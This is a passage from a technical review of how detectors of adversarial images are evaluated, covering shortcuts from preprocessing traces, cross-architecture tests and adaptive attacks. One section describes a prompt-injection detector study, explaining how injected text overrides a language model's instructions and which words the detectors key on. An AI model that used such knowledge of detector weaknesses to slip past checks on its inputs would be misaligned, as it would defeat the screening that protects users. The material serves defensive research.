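The difference on MNIST is real, and a detector can use it to catch attackers who ignore it. But an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and a harmless speck at the edge of a scanned digit would trigger a false alarm.

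Border pixels may also have inflated the measured accuracy of other detectors. Carlini and Wagner retrained two early detectors, one by Grosse and colleagues and one by Gong and colleagues, on examples from the C&W attack. On new MNIST digits, the detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of the clean images. The border could account for part of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, though perturbations are also harder to spot in photographs because photographs have more detail than digits.

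A detector can also learn what is typical of one collection of clean images. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector that breaks each image into patterns of varying fineness and position and passes the result to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. They trained it on Multi-PIE, a collection of face photographs, with a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation made to fool an image classifier on many images. The detector scored 95.4% and 99.6% on two other face collections but only 58.8% on ImageNet.

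The detector still caught 99.9% of the attacked ImageNet photographs, but it also flagged about 82% of the clean ones, a figure calculated from the reported precision and recall. Clean ImageNet photographs probably contain more fine detail than clean portraits, and the detector had learned to treat such detail as a sign of attack. When Wang, Qi and colleagues trained the detector on ImageNet instead, its accuracy was above 99% on all three face collections.

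### Rounding, clipping, resizing and compression

Several routine steps in preparing images can create a shortcut if they affect one class and not the other.

Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, while attack programs calculate with fractions. If researchers pass the attack's output directly to the detector without saving it as an image file, the clean images contain only whole numbers and most of the adversarial ones contain fractions. FGSM with ε = 4 adds or subtracts whole numbers, so its images would lack this trace. A detector that relied on fractions would detect C&W and miss FGSM, so it would look over-specialised to C&W even though it had learned nothing specific to C&W.

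Rounding can also remove the attack, because any change smaller than half a step disappears when the image is saved. An attack with ε below 0.5 on this scale therefore leaves no adversarial examples in an 8-bit file. Detecting such perturbations is unnecessary when inputs come as ordinary files.

Clipping resets pixel values that the attack has pushed below 0 or above 255. If a program omits this step, a single value of 258 is enough to identify the image as adversarial.

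Resizing matters because most classifiers accept only one image size. An attack program usually shrinks the photograph first and perturbs the small version. If other software shrinks the clean photographs in a different way, the two classes will differ slightly in sharpness.

JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces, while PNG keeps every pixel value. A clean JPEG photograph has been compressed once. If the attack program saves its output as JPEG, the adversarial copy has been compressed twice, and the second compression changes the image again.

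### JPEG traces in the detection of generated images

Researchers have measured the problem of compression in a related field, the detection of AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a dataset that combines real photographs from ImageNet with a similar number of images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, most saved at a quality of 96 out of 100, and the generated images are PNG files. The paper lists five other datasets with much the same mismatch.

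ResNet-50 detectors, each trained on one generator's images, were almost perfect on new images from the same generator. But they classified many generated test images as real photographs after JPEG compression, even at a quality of 95. The detectors may have been relying on JPEG traces, but compression might also have erased whatever traces the generator had left.

To decide between these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues turned to real photographs of faces in PNG format. Real photographs contain no generator traces that compression could erase. These are the results for the detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator:

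| Format of the real photographs | Share that the detector called real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

The detector classified one in five of the uncompressed faces as generated. Light compression of the same faces reduced this to one in twenty, so the detector evidently treated JPEG traces as a sign of a real photograph.

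Image size was a second shortcut. BigGAN generates images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the detector trained on them recognised most real photographs but did worse on very small ones, with a side between 100 and 150 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained detectors on images that all had the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet the average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. Some scores fell. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, a different generator with the same image size, which suggests that size had inflated the earlier result. Equalising only the JPEG quality, in an earlier step, had slightly improved accuracy across generators. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a shortcut present in every part of the dataset to help the detectors on every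 generator. They suggest that, without the shortcut, the detectors had to learn traces that better survive resizing and compression.

A common remedy is to compress training images at random quality levels. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this only partly works, because the real photographs had already been compressed and the generated images had not.

Unlike a generated image, an adversarial image starts as a clean photograph and inherits that photograph's compression history. Only processing steps that come after the attack, or that the clean images skip, can leave traces that separate the classes, so the effect may well be smaller than for generated images.

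### Controls for processing traces

The most direct control is to process both classes identically. Researchers send the clean images through the attack program with the perturbation set to zero, then save and reload both classes in the same way. If the detector's score drops, it had relied on differences in processing. Researchers who study generated images use versions of this control. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) describes an earlier proposal to pass real images through the data-loading code used to train the generator. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a dataset that stores both real and generated images in raw format.

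Random noise of the same size as the perturbation, labelled clean, tests whether the detector responds to any disturbance. For FGSM with ε = 4, the matching noise adds or subtracts 4 at random for each pixel. C&W changes some pixels more than others, so the matching noise should keep the size of each change and randomise its sign. If the detector flags the noisy images too, it has not learned to distinguish perturbations aimed at the classifier from random ones.

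Failed attacks are images that went through the full attack but that the classifier still labels correctly. If a detector flags them as often as successful attacks, it detects the use of the attack, whether or not the attack fooled the classifier. A defender may want to catch failed attempts, but such a detector may miss adversarial examples made with a different method.

Finally, researchers can test the detector on examples made by a second implementation of the same attack with the same settings. Two implementations of PGD may differ in how they round, clip or choose a starting point. If the score drops, the detector depended on details specific to the first implementation.

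Two hypothetical detectors that protect a digit classifier show why one control is not enough. One flags any image with a non-zero border pixel, and the other flags any image with a fractional pixel value. Every image from the original attack program has both features, so both detectors catch them all.

| Control | Border-pixel detector | Fraction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Save both classes as 8-bit files | Still catches every attack | Catches none |
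| Add noise of ±4 to clean images | Flags all of them | Flags none |
| Test on failed attacks | Flags all of them | Flags all of them |
| Use a second program that rounds its output | Still catches every attack | Catches none |

Identical processing shows that the fraction detector relies on a trace of how the data were made, but it misses the same fault in the border-pixel detector. Whole-number noise detects the fault in the border-pixel detector but misses it in the fraction detector. Failed attacks detect it in both, but don't show which cue either detector uses.

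Wang, Qi and colleagues used a version of the noise control in training. They added images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (isolated black and white pixels) or compression, and labelled them clean. They do not state that they matched the noise to the size of the attack. The false-positive rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Harmless change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
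|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1% | 7.2% | 16.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.0% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
| Compression | 7.2% | 1.5% | 9.4% |

The detector still caught at least 92% of the attacks in every case, so it was not simply flagging all noise, but salt-and-pepper noise more than doubled its false alarms on CIFAR-10. The detector did better with compression on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is odd because compression should make the task harder. By their own description, Wang, Qi and colleagues compressed only images labelled clean, so the detector may have learned to treat compression as a sign that an image was clean.

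They recommend adding examples of whatever changes a defender considers harmless to the training data. But the detector may then learn to accept only the harmless examples that resemble the ones added.

### Suspicious-looking prompts that are harmless

An experiment on prompt injection shows this kind of over-fitting. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text to override a large language model's instructions, and some systems use a learned detector to block such text before the model reads it. These attacks are whole passages rather than slight changes to an input, but researchers train and test the detectors in much the same way as detectors of adversarial examples.

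In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two language models, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT, as detectors on 27,093 labelled prompts. They kept all paraphrases of a source prompt on the same side of the split. On the held-out test set, the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.983, respectively.

They also tested the detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system instructions. The researchers had 600 of these written to look like attacks, and selected the other 872 by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions. The detectors flagged between 31% and 48% of each group.

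Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data and trained both detectors again. They removed duplicates so that the additions had no overlap with any evaluation set. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| | DeBERTa-v3, before | DeBERTa-v3, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the held-out test set | 0.9882 | 0.9890 | 0.9831 | 0.9833 |
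| False-positive rate, curated prompts | 0.4813 | 0.0010 | 0.4843 | 0.0123 |
| False-positive rate, external prompts | 0.3144 | 0.3101 | 0.4606 | 0.3899 |

For DeBERTa-v3, false alarms on the 600 curated prompts fell from about 289 to fewer than one on average. On the 872 external prompts, they went from about 274 to 270, which is within the noise. DistilBERT improved by 7 points on the external prompts, but the improvement varied too much between runs to be statistically significant (p = 0.13).

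This is direct evidence that removing overlap is not enough. The additions overlapped with neither group of test prompts, so overlap cannot explain why the false-positive rate fell almost to zero on one group and stayed high on the other. The likely reason is that the curated test prompts resembled the additions much more closely than the external ones did. If Shire and Kim had tested only on curated prompts, they could have truthfully reported disjoint data and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 1/300 of the rate on the external prompts.

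Adding more prompts of the same kind did not help either. Shire and Kim added 100, 200, 300 or 419 prompts and found no steady change in the external rate. They did not try adding prompts that resemble the external ones, which might work better.

It is less certain what the detectors responded to. Shire and Kim also trained a simpler detector, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each prompt. It gave heavy weight to words such as "disregard", "system" and "instructions", which are common in harmless discussions of security. They hypothesize that the two language models use similar shortcuts. In support of this, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the external prompts that had command-like phrasing and 25% of the rest. The prompt's source also had a smaller, separate effect.

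These rates come from a test designed to provoke false alarms. On the ordinary harmless prompts in the held-out set, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2%.

### How common shortcuts are in security research

Malware detectors can also use the source of the data as a shortcut. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. A detector using Drebin, an established method for describing apps to a classifier, caught 96.4% of the malware. When they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. With a second method, the rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%.

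The cause was visible in the detector's weights. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the detector was partly recognising the store. The problem had little effect on accuracy, which fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% for Drebin, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

Arp and colleagues call such cues spurious correlations and list them among ten common pitfalls. They recommend methods that show which features a model's decisions depend on, and advise researchers to define in advance which cues are legitimate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading their list before designing an experiment.

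They reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences to find out how common the pitfalls are, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping, where training uses information that would not be available in practice, in 73%.

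The reviewers found spurious correlations clearly present in 20% of the papers. The true share may be higher, because they could not always tell from the text whether a paper had the problem, especially when it included no attempt to explain its model's decisions. The papers cover malware, network intrusion and other security problems, so the figures are only a rough guide to how common the problem is in work on detectors of adversarial examples.

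## Dependence on the base classifier: results from ResNets and other CNNs

All the controls for processing traces, and most unseen-attack tests, keep the base classifier fixed. A detector can pass them all and still fail when its owner replaces the classifier or an attacker prepares the images on a different network. Papers often address this concern by reporting results "on a ResNet and a CNN", but a ResNet is a CNN, so these results cover only one family of networks.

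### Why the network matters

Many detectors use the base classifier's activations, and what an activation means depends on the network that computes it. Suppose a hidden layer has two units with activations a and b, and a detector's score is a − b. Swapping the two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's output for any image, but it changes the detector's score to b − a, so a ROC-AUC of 0.9 would become 0.1.

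Training doesn't fix the order of the units, so two training runs of the same architecture can order them differently, and in practice the runs differ in much more than order. A new architecture adds further mismatches, such as different numbers of channels. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels at the ends of their four stages. MobileNetV2, a compact CNN designed for phones, has 24, 32, 96 and 1,280 channels at roughly corresponding points, so a detector built for a ResNet doesn't fit it.

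Normalisation, the step that keeps activations in a sensible range, also differs. ResNets usually rescale each channel with statistics saved from training (batch normalisation), while transformers usually compute the statistics afresh from each input (layer normalisation). If an attack doubled every activation entering this step, layer normalisation would cancel the change and batch normalisation would pass it on. A detector that had learned to rely on large activations would then work on the ResNet but not on the transformer.

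The attack depends on the network too, because FGSM, PGD and C&W all follow gradients that depend on the network's weights. The perturbations in a detector's training data therefore reflect one particular network, even if the detector takes only pixels as input.

### What a vision transformer computes

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small area of its input, with the same weights at every position. A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares and turns each square into a vector, called a token. In every layer, the tokens then exchange information through attention:

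Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the tokens, and d is the length of each row of K. The softmax turns the similarities between rows of Q and rows of K into weights that add to 1, so each token receives a weighted average of the rows of V. The weights depend on the image. A token in one corner can use information from the opposite corner in the first layer, while a CNN with small filters needs many layers to do the same.

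ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, adds a classification token, and keeps 768 numbers per token in all twelve layers. In a ResNet, the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows in later stages. *ViTGuard* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector designed around these differences. It hides some of the patches, has another model fill them in, and compares the attention weights or the classification token for the original and reconstructed images. A standard ResNet has no attention weights or classification token, so the detector would have to be redesigned to work with one.

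If we count families instead of architectures, a method that works on a ResNet and on VGG16 has a sample of one, not two.

### Three tests called cross-architecture

Researchers use the term for three different experiments:

| Test | Network the detector reads | Network attacked | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A new backbone, with a new detector trained on it | The new backbone | The method works on that backbone |
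| Transferred examples | The original backbone | Another network | A trained detector recognises attacks prepared elsewhere |
| Swapped backbone | A new backbone, with the old detector | The new backbone | A trained detector survives a change of base classifier |

Most published results, including those of Metzen and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, come from retraining tests.

Transferred examples cannot change the false-positive rate, because clean images still go through the original network. Swapping the backbone also changes the activations of clean images, so a threshold chosen on the old network may flag nearly everything or nothing.

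An adversarial image made to fool one network may not fool another, which raises the question of whether to label it adversarial when testing a detector that protects the second network. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk found that adversarial examples do not readily transfer between CNNs and transformers. Suppose someone attacks 1,000 images on a transformer, and 200 of them also fool the ResNet that the detector protects. The detector flags 190 of those 200 and 110 of the other 800. It has caught 30% of the attacked images but 95% of those that fooled the ResNet, and a paper should report both figures.

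*MetaAdvDet* (Chen Ma and colleagues, 2019) includes an early cross-architecture benchmark, in which the training examples are made on one classifier and the test examples on another. Before the test, its detector gets a few labelled examples of the new kind. A good score is therefore evidence that the detector adapts quickly, but does not establish that it works on unfamiliar examples without that help.

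### Moving a trained detector to another backbone

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, ran the swapped-backbone test and then tried to repair the damage. Their detector reads activations at four depths of the base classifier. It reduces each channel to a single number, and a small trained layer, the projection, converts the numbers from each depth into a vector of length 128. The four vectors v₁ to v₄ become the nodes of a graph, with links of strength

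Aᵢⱼ = (max(0, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) + [i = j]) / Σₙ (max(0, cos(vᵢ, vₙ)) + [i = n])

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and [i = j] is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise. Depths whose vectors point in similar directions get strong links, and the strengths of the links from each node add up to 1. In two rounds of message passing, each node mixes the other nodes' vectors into its own, weighted by link strength. A small network then computes a score from the result and the links.

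They trained this detector on PGD examples with ε = 8/255, made on the old base classifier, and compared several ways of protecting a new one. Direct reuse keeps the detector as it is. Training from scratch builds a new detector of the same design. A third option freezes the graph part and trains only new projections. GraphRectify, their proposal, does this too and also corrects each new vector:

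ṽᵢ = vᵢᵗ + 0.1 · tanh(Rᵢ(vᵢᵗ, vᵢˢ))

The vector vᵢᵗ comes from the new backbone, vᵢˢ comes from the old backbone for the same image, and Rᵢ is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction changes each entry by at most 0.1.

These are the ROC-AUC values, averaged over three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10), four attacks, three random seeds and five amounts of training data for the new backbone, from 1% to 100%:

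| Old → new backbone | Direct reuse | From scratch | Frozen graph, new projections | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.717 | 0.850 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.877 |

Direct reuse clearly failed. How much the failure says about architecture is another matter, because several things changed at once.

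One complication is that all four attacks were detector-aware: they raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's score at the same time. This can push even a useless detector below 0.5. Suppose a detector's scores on the new backbone are pure noise, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and the attack lowers every score by δ. Then

ROC-AUC = Φ(−δ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 1.5 this gives 0.14. Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret values below 0.5 as a ranking that the new backbone does not preserve. That may be right, but noise plus an attacker who pushes the scores down would give the same numbers. Running an ordinary attack as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

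Direct reuse copied the trained projections only where the channel counts matched and left the others at their random starting values. None of MobileNetV2's four channel counts match those of ResNet-18, so all its projections were random. Its score of 0.141 therefore comes from a detector whose first layer was untrained, and it deserves little weight as evidence about trained detectors. The two ResNets have matching counts, so their scores are more meaningful. But the standard deviations over the three seeds were 0.134 and 0.085, so the difference between 0.444 and 0.311 could be chance.

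The experiment also lacks a control in which the new backbone is another ResNet-18 trained from a different seed. The example of the swapped units suggests that direct reuse could fail there too. The results therefore show that a detector of this kind fails when the network changes, but not how much of the loss in performance comes from the change of architecture.

The two middle columns probably give the most informative comparison. When moved from one ResNet to another, the frozen graph with new projections did as well as a detector trained from scratch, but on MobileNetV2 it did worse by 0.064. So the later part of the detector had learned something that transferred within the ResNet family, but less well to a different kind of CNN.

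### What the adapted detector gains

GraphRectify beat training from scratch for every seed, by 0.037 on average. But this gain depends on the old backbone, which has to keep running beside the new one. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the old backbone's vectors with zeros, the average fell to 0.819, below the 0.840 for training from scratch. Unlike the detector trained from scratch, the adapted detector uses activations from both networks, so its advantage could come more from the extra activations than from anything the old detector had learned. Training a new detector from scratch on both networks' activations would have tested this.

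The training budgets were unequal too. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the new detector got five short passes over the data, while the frozen graph had ten passes on the old backbone before its adaptation began. More data did not help the new detector on CIFAR-10, where its ROC-AUC was 0.910 with 5% of the data and 0.888 with all of it, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

The attacks may also have been weaker against GraphRectify than against the other detectors. The paper describes the old backbone's vectors as "detached" at inference, which in neural-network software means that gradients do not pass back through them. If the attack code kept this setting, the attack could not account for how changing the image affects the score through the old network.

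The gain was also uneven. GraphRectify averaged 0.938 on SVHN, against 0.819 for training from scratch, and 0.915 against 0.897 on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, the averages over the five amounts of data come to 0.776 for GraphRectify and 0.803 for training from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch scored 0.789 overall, against 0.764 for GraphRectify. This is a problem because a shortage of data is one of the main reasons to reuse a detector. At the usual threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify classified 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% for the detectors trained from scratch.

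All the backbones were convolutional. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call transformers an important next step and note that someone would first have to decide which transformer outputs to use as nodes.

### Attacks made on other networks

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, ran a transferred-example test that includes a transformer. Their method decides whether a whole batch of inputs differs statistically from clean images, using the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They made adversarial examples with five attacks at ε = 4/255 on that ResNet-18, on two wide ResNets (28 and 70 layers) and on Swin, a transformer whose attention works within local windows. They also ran SAMMD, an earlier method of the same type. The table gives the share of attacked batches that each method detected, with 50 images per batch and a target false-alarm rate of 5%:

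| Network attacked | SAMMD, AutoAttack | SAMMD, FGSM | SAMMD, mean of five attacks | USAD, each of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.995 | 0.610 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 0.387 | 0.769 | 0.379 | 1.000 |
| Wide ResNet-70 | 0.398 | 0.792 | 0.365 | 1.000 |
| Swin | 0.365 | 0.600 | 0.391 | 1.000 |

SAMMD's average fell by about 40% when the attack came from a network other than the protected one. The family of the substitute network hardly mattered, and the fall was no larger for the transformer than for the wide ResNets. This goes somewhat against the idea that transformers are the hard case, though the experiment covered only one transformer and one dataset. FGSM is an exception, since SAMMD detected it more often when it came from a wide ResNet.

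USAD's scores are perfect, so they cannot reveal any difference between networks. They also apply to batches, in which a weak signal adds up, so they cannot be compared with the scores of detectors that judge one image at a time. Suppose an attack raises the average score of an image by half a standard deviation. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector that looks at single images catches 13% of the attacked ones, while a detector that averages 50 scores catches 97% of the attacked batches.

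Zhou and colleagues also ran retraining tests on ImageNet classifiers, in which the method uses activations from the network under attack. USAD combines two statistics, one of which measures how widely the activations in a batch spread out. On ResNet-50, this statistic alone detected 4.3% of FGSM batches at ε = 1/255 and 99.7% at 8/255. On ViT-B/16, it detected 53.3% at 1/255 and 81.1% at 3/255, but only 64.3% at 8/255. Larger perturbations on the transformer were therefore not reliably easier for this statistic to detect, even though the method had recomputed everything for the new backbone. The second statistic, which measures how activations respond to added noise, made up for this weakness by detecting every FGSM batch on ViT-B/16.

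### Checking what changed in a cross-model table

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) report a cross-model test whose result looks very good, but it is hard to tell which of the three tests it is.

Their detector compares two representations of an image. The first is the image's activations in the base classifier. To make the second, they multiply each pixel value by a power of ten and move it to the next prime number up or down, depending on a secret bit. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. This rounding may remove a small perturbation that still changes the activations. The detector finds the image's neighbours in each representation, both nearby images and more distant cluster centres, and measures how much the two neighbourhoods differ. A support vector machine classifies the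 image from six such measurements.

In one experiment, they trained on FGSM and PGD examples made on a ResNet-18 and tested on four other attacks against the same network. In another, they trained on ResNet-18 examples and tested on examples from a network they label "FourierNet (FNet)". In each cell below, the accuracy on ResNet-18 examples comes first and the accuracy on FNet examples second:

| Test attack | Prime quantization | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing |
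|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 97.5% → 95% | 71% → 54% | 90% → 73.5% |
| Square | 93.5% → 87% | 88% → 51% | 94.5% → 77% |
| Spatial | 95.5% → 94% | 86% → 64% | 92.5% → 74% |
| Patch | 95% → 96% | 91% → 57% | 89.5% → 72.5% |

The Square attack searches randomly and uses only the classifier's outputs, the spatial attack rotates and shifts the image, and the patch attack changes one small area. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after smoothing the image.

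If the results are taken at face value, the prime-quantization detector lost at most 6.5 points, while the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues fell to near chance on two or three attacks. Two other baselines, MetaAdvDet and the autoencoder method MagNet, scored about 50% on FNet. This is not evidence of a problem with the new architecture, because MetaAdvDet had also scored about 50% on ResNet-18, and MagNet had exceeded 50% there only on C&W. Kaul and colleagues gave MetaAdvDet a single labelled example to adapt to, which may partly explain its low scores.

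The tables don't give false-positive rates, but these follow from the reported precision and recall if half the test images are clean, which is consistent with the reported accuracies. If recall is r and precision is p, the false-positive rate is r(1/p − 1). For feature squeezing, this gives 10% for every attack on ResNet-18 and 44% for every attack on FNet. If only the source of the attacks had changed, clean images would have gone through the same classifier with the same threshold, and the rate would have stayed at 10%. Something that affects the results on clean images must have changed too, most likely the classifier whose predictions the method compares.

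The Mahalanobis detector's false-positive rate was about 8% in both experiments, while its detection rate fell from 51–90% to 10–37%. We would expect this if the adversarial examples were transferred, or if the backbone was swapped and a new threshold chosen. The columns of one table may therefore come from different tests.

Another difficulty is that the second network's label, FNet, is ambiguous. FNet is best known as a Google language model that replaces attention with Fourier transforms, and the label alone does not show whether Kaul and colleagues used a version of it for images. Such a network would not be a CNN, which would make the result much more interesting.

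They also attacked a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where their detector's accuracy was between 93.7% and 98.7%, similar to its accuracy on ResNet-18. They do not state whether they refitted the detector for the transformer, so this could be a test of the detector after retraining or a harder test of whether a detector fitted to another classifier still works.

Some of the baseline figures in that comparison contradict each other. For the Square attack on ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.89, which implies a false-positive rate of about 12%. A ROC curve never falls as the false-positive rate increases, so if it passes through a detection rate t at a false-positive rate f, the area under it is at least t(1 − f). That is 0.78 here, but the reported ROC-AUC is 0.55. Such errors do not necessarily affect the results for the new detector, but they are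 a reason to wait for a replication before relying on its lead over the others.

### Detectors that do not read the base classifier

A detector does not have to use the base classifier. FeatureLens uses only the image, and the detector by Zhang and colleagues uses CLIP instead. If the owner replaces the base classifier, these detectors give every image the same score as before, so their false-positive rate does not change and the failure that direct reuse caused in GraphRectify's experiments cannot occur.

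A detector that takes no input from the base classifier can still depend on the network used to generate its training attacks. If it was trained only on perturbations that follow a ResNet's gradients, it may fail to detect perturbations that follow a transformer's gradients. The transferred-example test is therefore still necessary for such a detector.

Kaul and colleagues report detection accuracy between 83% and 91% on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and a model from the Qwen series, across three datasets and three attacks. They present this as transfer across models. But they made the attacks on CLIP, and their detector also used CLIP's features, so switching the model that received the images changed neither the network under attack nor the network that supplied the detector's features. The results support using a separate encoder, but they do not test the detector on an unfamiliar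 architecture.

Attacks can even be easier to detect from a separate network's activations than from those of the network under attack. Zhou and colleagues' spread statistic detected 32.1% of PGD batches made on the 28-layer wide ResNet when computed from that network's own activations, and all of them when computed from the ResNet-18's. SAMMD showed the opposite pattern, detecting 74.8% of AutoAttack batches using the wide ResNet and 38.7% using the ResNet-18. Which network works better seems to depend on the statistic and the attack.

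A detector that does not use the base classifier cannot determine whether a perturbation still fools that classifier. After a change of classifier, some old adversarial examples become harmless, but the detector still flags them. This may be a problem for a defender who mainly wants to avoid rejecting usable images, but not for one who wants to know about every attempted attack.

### A crossed test design

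A better test would vary the attack and the architecture together, and exclude a whole family of each from training and from the selection of settings and thresholds. The architecture families could be ResNets (ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet), other CNNs (VGG16 and MobileNetV2) and transformers (ViT and Swin). Training each architecture twice, from different seeds, would give twelve base classifiers. The second run would provide a control that GraphRectify lacked, by showing how much worse a detector performs when the base classifier's weights change but its architecture does not.

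Suppose researchers train a detector on FGSM and PGD examples made on the two CNN families. They set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate and find these detection rates, which are made up:

| Test attack | Examples made on CNNs | Examples made on transformers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 95% | 88% |
| DeepFool and C&W | 85% | 50% |

Changing only the architecture lowers the measured rate by 7 points, and changing only the attack lowers it by 10. If the two losses added up, changing both would leave 78%, but the measured rate is 50%, 28 points lower. Researchers who tested unseen attacks and unseen architectures separately would miss this extra drop, although a real attacker may well use both.

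To see how much of this is over-specialisation, the researchers can measure the transfer loss against a second detector, trained on DeepFool and C&W examples from transformers. If the second detector catches 55%, the loss is only 5 points and the problem is the detector's design. If it catches 90%, the loss is 40 points and the main problem is over-specialisation.

For a detector that reads activations, "architecture" in this table could mean the network the attacker used or the network the detector reads. The two cases should have separate tables, one with transferred examples and one with a swapped backbone. The second table should also state how much data from the new backbone was used to adapt the detector, since GraphRectify's results changed so much between 1% and 5%.

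These tests are limited by the shortage of classifier families. If a method passes with each of three families held out in turn, the sample size is three, and the earlier bound on the share of failures is 63%. Adding another ResNet would not lower that bound. Computing power is not a serious obstacle for small images, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far obtained 2,700 separate results on a single GPU.

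## Attackers who know about the detector

Even a crossed test uses attacks that researchers fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about the detector can search for inputs that fool it and the classifier at the same time. A detector's score on a fixed test set, however varied, may be very weak evidence of how well it would withstand that search.

### Average error and worst-case error

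Let f be the whole protected system, which either assigns an image a class or rejects it (written ⊥). It fails on an attacked image if it accepts the image and assigns a wrong class. Suppose the testers draw a labelled image (x, y) from some distribution and an attack a from some collection. Their test set then estimates

Average error = E over (x, y) and a of 1[f(a(x)) ∉ {y, ⊥}]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can use any image x̂ within distance ε of the original faces a different quantity:

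Worst-case error = E over (x, y) of max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1[f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}]

Both average over images, but the second counts an image as a failure if even one permitted perturbation gets through.

A system's average error on random perturbations can be far lower than its worst-case error. With ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number values, so the image has up to 9³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with over 2,900 digits. If a system failed on one in a trillion of these versions for every image, its average error would be practically zero, but its worst-case error would be 100%.

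Testing more attacks closes only part of this gap. Suppose a detector misses 5% of images under each of 20 attacks, so its average error is 5%. If the misses are independent, an attacker who tries all 20 on every image succeeds on 64% of images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends reporting this figure, based on the best attack for each image, instead of the result of the single best attack. Researchers can compute it from the runs that fill an ordinary matrix of attacks. But it is still only a lower limit on the worst-case error, because a better search might find failures that these attacks missed, and nothing like Hoeffding's inequality provides an upper limit.

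### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors from seven papers in the same 2017 study that traced one detector's success to the border pixels of MNIST digits. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed even against the unaware attacker, and all ten failed against the fully informed one. For detectors described earlier, the table gives the average size (ℓ2) of the perturbation that this attacker needed, with pixel values on a scale of about 1:

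| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman and colleagues, density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Feinman and colleagues, dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The detectors in the first two rows had caught nearly all ordinary C&W attacks on new digits, so they had not simply memorised their training images. They caught none of the attacks by an informed attacker, who had to change the digits only slightly more than in the ordinary attacks.

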